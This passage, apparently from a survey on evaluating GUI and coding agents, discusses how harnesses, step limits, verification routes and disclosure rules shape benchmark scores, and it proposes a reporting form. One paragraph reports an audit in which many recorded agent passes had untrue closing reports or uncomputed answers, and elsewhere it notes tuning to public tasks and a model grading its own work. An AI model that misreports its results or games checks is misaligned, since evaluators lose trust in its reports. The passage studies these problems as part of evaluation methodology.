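A table that mixes scores from a shared harness with scores from developers' own harnesses does not compare models fairly. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In one shared harness, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, Opus 4.5 scored 55.4%. Using that score alongside the other models' shared-harness scores would widen the gap between first and sixth place from 4.9 points to 14.4.

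The choice also matters on OSWorld-Verified. In Yutori's copy of the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% by itself, well behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 80.7%. Sonnet scores 81.5% inside a framework from the company Pointer that can also write code. Someone choosing a model to build on has good reason to prefer Muse Spark, but someone buying a finished agent would see almost no difference between Muse Spark and Sonnet in Pointer's framework.

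A tester with enough money can answer both questions by running several models in several harnesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest using at least two of each and keeping the tasks, machines, checker and stopping rules constant.

### What three phone benchmarks chose

Feng and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao models on AppSim-Bench, their benchmark of simulated apps, using the developers' official prompts. They ran Claude, GPT and Gemini in an adapted version of M3A, the simple agent released with AndroidWorld. All these models had 50 steps per task and a temperature of zero, but their inputs and actions differed. The M3A models received a second copy of each screenshot with numbered boxes and could open any app by name. The Qwen prompt has no action for opening an app and limits the model to one sentence of thought per step.

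The four best models all used the same harness, M3A, and were practically tied at 49.6% to 50.3%, within four tasks of each other out of 557. The next model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, scored 39.1% with its official prompt. Part of that 11-point gap may come from the harness, but the published scores aren't enough to tell how much.

Sui and colleagues came closer to comparing each model in its best harness on AndroidDaily, their test on commercial apps. They used the developer's official protocol if there was one, and otherwise tuned the settings for the best performance. This keeps models without an official protocol from scoring lower because of poor settings, but the paper doesn't specify which models they tuned or on which tasks. If they tuned on AndroidDaily's own tasks, those models had an advantage over the others.

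Every agent on AndroidDaily had the same limits of 60 steps and 40 minutes, which favored fast models. Gemini 3 Flash took 14.7 seconds per step and completed 62.0% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro took 30.0 seconds and completed 58.6%. Sui and colleagues report that Pro often ran out of time on long tasks. Pro might well have come first with a longer limit.

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept each agent framework as its developers had designed it. Its 240 phone tasks include many with vague instructions, such as "Order a hamburger meal", where the agent should ask the user what they want. Models that came without a framework ran in another adaptation of M3A, with an added action for asking questions. AutoGLM, a specialized phone model, ran only in its official harness because it couldn't follow the common harness's instructions well enough.

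AutoGLM's official harness had no way to ask the user questions. The agent completed 65.2% of the tasks when instructions were detailed and none when they were vaguest. This is a fair result for the agent as released, because users would face the same limitation. Sun and colleagues also write that AutoGLM showed "zero willingness to interact", but their test can't establish that because the model had no way to ask. The description fits Qwen3-VL-8B better, because it had an action for asking the user and hardly used it.

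### How OSWorld-Verified checks a result

Before July 2025, most OSWorld scores came from developers' own test runs. XLANG Lab found that people who discovered a broken task had little reason to report it. Some corrected their private copies, and some changed tasks to get higher scores. The lab set up a verified leaderboard so that agents would run on one platform.

The current rules on the *OSWorld* site give developers two ways to get a score verified. In the first, the developer arranges a meeting with the maintainers, who run the agent's code and report the score. The developer has to let them publish the code and a report explaining how the agent works, but can keep access to the model private. In the second, a "trusted institution" runs the test and shares its monitoring data and trajectories, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. The maintainers publish the verified trajectories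 and list self-reported scores separately.

The first route is good evidence that the published code produces roughly the published score. The second is weaker evidence because the maintainers are checking somebody else's records. Neither route can reveal whether a model was trained on the tasks. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a private model's result, because the company may change or withdraw the model.

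Phone benchmarks would benefit from a similar rule. Without published evaluation code, Gu and colleagues couldn't rerun UI-Venus-1.5-30B.

The OSWorld site separates agent frameworks from single models, and divides the models into specialized ones, trained specifically for computer use, and general ones. The boundaries aren't always clear. Yutori's copy lists one version of ByteDance's UI-TARS as general and another as specialized, although both entries link to the same technical report.

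Other labels describe how each run worked. Comparing related entries gives an idea of what the labels are worth:

| Label | Entries | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 15, 50 and 100 steps | 42.9%, 58.1%, 62.9% |
| Multiple attempts | Agent S3 with GPT-5: one attempt, or a choice from ten | 62.6%, 69.9% |
| Code actions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, and in Pointer's framework with code | 72.1%, 81.5% |
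| Accessibility tree | AutoGLM-OS-9B with the tree, and a later version without it | 47.3%, 48.0% |
| Number of runs | Holo3-35B-A3B, two runs | 80.4%, standard deviation 2.2 |

Only the first two rows come close to isolating one setting. The framework changes more than the ability to write code, and the two AutoGLM versions are different models. But the labels mark differences that can change a score by 7 to 20 points, so readers should filter by them before comparing agents.

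Of the 68 entries for models without code or accessibility-tree access, 55 come from a single run, but the table gives their standard deviation as 0.0. The standard deviation should be blank, because one run can't show variation. Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points with one run each, so their order is much less certain than the two zeros imply.

Yutori's copy also has no column for whether the agent attempted 361 or 369 tasks, although the maintainers ask developers to state this. It doesn't show reasoning effort, cost or which of the two verification routes was used.

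Reasoning effort can change which model appears to lead. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*, which labels reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort fully completes 44.3% of tasks, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%. At high effort, Opus 5 completes 36.9% and would rank behind Muse Spark. The leaderboard also has two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort that differ by 13 points, which the effort label doesn't explain.

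### Compulsory disclosure and the objections to it

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks can't be used to compare models unless the harness is public. They propose a "harness card" to accompany every result. The card covers the machine and its limits, the tools, what the model sees of earlier steps, the rules for retrying and stopping, what the software records, how it checks the output, and the agent's permissions.

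Their stronger claim, that the harness often matters more than the model, relies partly on an experiment with three models chosen for their similar ability. Disclosure matters even if that claim is wrong, because if changing the harness can move a score by even five points, readers need to know which harness produced it. Tang and colleagues, for example, failed to reproduce the scores of two models, and in both cases the developers hadn't disclosed their settings.

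The proposed card would need more fields to cover GUI agents, because it has none for image resolution, coordinate format or the delay before each screenshot.

#### Cost

Describing a harness takes little work because the tester already knows the settings, but testing several harnesses can be expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid only about $216 for 1,800 attempts at coding tasks, or 12 cents each. The best early OSWorld 2.0 run, however, cost $72 per task. At that rate, testing two models in two harnesses on all 108 tasks would cost about $31,000, without repeats.

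It would be reasonable to require disclosure for every result, and to require results from a second harness only when a paper claims that one model is better than another. A smaller set of tasks would let more teams meet these requirements.

#### Trade secrets

A company may have spent months on its harness, the software around the model, and not want competitors to copy it. OSWorld-Verified's compromise protects only the model, so it doesn't help a company whose main advantage is its harness.

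A separate track for finished products would let a company keep its code private, provided independent testers ran the product and published its limits, cost, number of attempts and results. Readers could use that score to choose a product, but not as evidence about the model inside it. Researchers would still need a track that holds the harness constant. Having both tracks addresses the objection that separating model and harness is artificial because customers buy them together.

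#### Maintenance

Shared protocols need maintenance. OSWorld needed a major repair, and the official leaderboard for its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has already had trouble staying current. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted on 3 September that the official board hadn't changed since 25 June. Yutori adds results it finds elsewhere, including one for its own agent, so its leaderboard isn't a fully independent replacement.

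XLANG Lab recommends keeping both central and independent testing. Independent testers can share the work if they use the same numbered release, but a version number doesn't specify the whole protocol. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes tests on the official OSWorld 2.0 release of 24 June, with the official machine image and evaluation procedure. But Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus served as the agent, the simulated user and the model judge, so it graded some of its own work. XLANG Lab had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, so part of the checker differed even though the tasks were the same.

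Volunteers may do little of this maintenance without some reward. The CUBE Registry, a public catalog of benchmarks, has a "reproducibility journal" on its *OSWorld* page, where testers can record how the same reference agents score over time. This would be a good way to detect changes in an environment. The journal has no ranking, and the page lists no submissions.

#### Ageing harnesses

A common harness can become outdated as models improve. AppSim-Bench and AmbiBench both adapt M3A, which dates from 2024. Its numbered boxes matter less now that the best models can work from plain screenshots. The boxes can also be missing when commercial apps provide incomplete screen data. Sun and colleagues traced weak results for Fairy, another agent that relies on the boxes, to this problem.

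Maintainers can give the harness a version number too. When they release a new version, they can run a few reference models on both the old and the new one and publish the differences in score. The new harness will help some models more than others, so a single conversion factor wouldn't work and important comparisons would still need new runs.

#### Tuning to a fixed test

Even with disclosure, developers can adjust an agent until it does well on public tasks, as the openJiuwen team did with its published working rules for OSWorld.

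Hidden tasks make this kind of tuning much harder. But they prevent outsiders from finding and reporting broken tasks and faulty checkers, and OSWorld needed about 300 such reports. When the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the hidden instructions and screenshots during the test. Maintainers can reduce both problems by using each hidden set for a limited time, then publishing its tasks and runs and switching to a new set.

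Published runs let other people check a score without repeating the test. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of long professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same result again, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether its closing report was true, and whether five repeats gave a stable result. Only 19 passes met all four conditions.

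The other 65 were not necessarily wrong, because a pass also failed the audit if the grader couldn't run offline or the agent was inconsistent. But some recorded passes scored zero when Sediqin and colleagues reran the grader on the saved output, which nobody could have discovered from the leaderboard.

### A compact reporting form

A short form can hold most of what a reader needs to compare two results. The last column applies it to the best score on AndroidDaily, Gemini 3 Flash's 62.0%, using the main text of Sui and colleagues' paper:

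| Field | What to report | Gemini 3 Flash on AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Version, number of tasks and all exclusions | 350 tasks in 94 apps, with fixed app versions. Missing: the version numbers |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort | Gemini 3 Flash. Missing: dated version and effort |
| Harness | Name, version, prompt, memory, and any tuning | Official protocol or the testers' own tuned settings. Missing: which of the two, and the prompt |
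| Inputs and actions | Images, text descriptions, image size, and every allowed action | Actions reached real phones through Android's debugging connection. Missing: exact inputs and list of actions |
| Limits | Steps, time and money | 60 steps and 40 minutes. No spending limit mentioned |
| Attempts | Attempts per task, full runs, and how the tester combined them | One attempt per task |
| Training exposure | Practice on the tasks, apps or solutions | Missing |
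| Checker | Version and error rates in both directions | GRADE, a model judge. In a sample labeled by people, it passed 12.9% of failed runs and failed 11.7% of successful ones |
| Interval | Method, and what it treats as random | None reported. The Wilson formula gives about 57% to 67% for 217 successes in 350 tasks |
| Released runs | Where to find the actions, screenshots and verdicts | Tasks, guidelines and evaluation code released, but not the runs |

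Sui and colleagues could still report some of the missing details, such as the prompt, the reasoning effort and the app versions. Only Google could usefully describe the training data. The variation between runs can probably no longer be measured, because the commercial apps have changed since the test and a new run would face different content.

The completed fields allow a rough estimate of the agent's true success rate. If GRADE's error rates were the same for this agent as for the whole sample, a true rate of about 65% would produce the recorded 62%. The judge's leniency raised the sample's average score, but it mostly benefits weak agents. Because error rates may differ between agents, other researchers could use the saved runs to have people label this agent's 350 attempts and measure its error rates directly.
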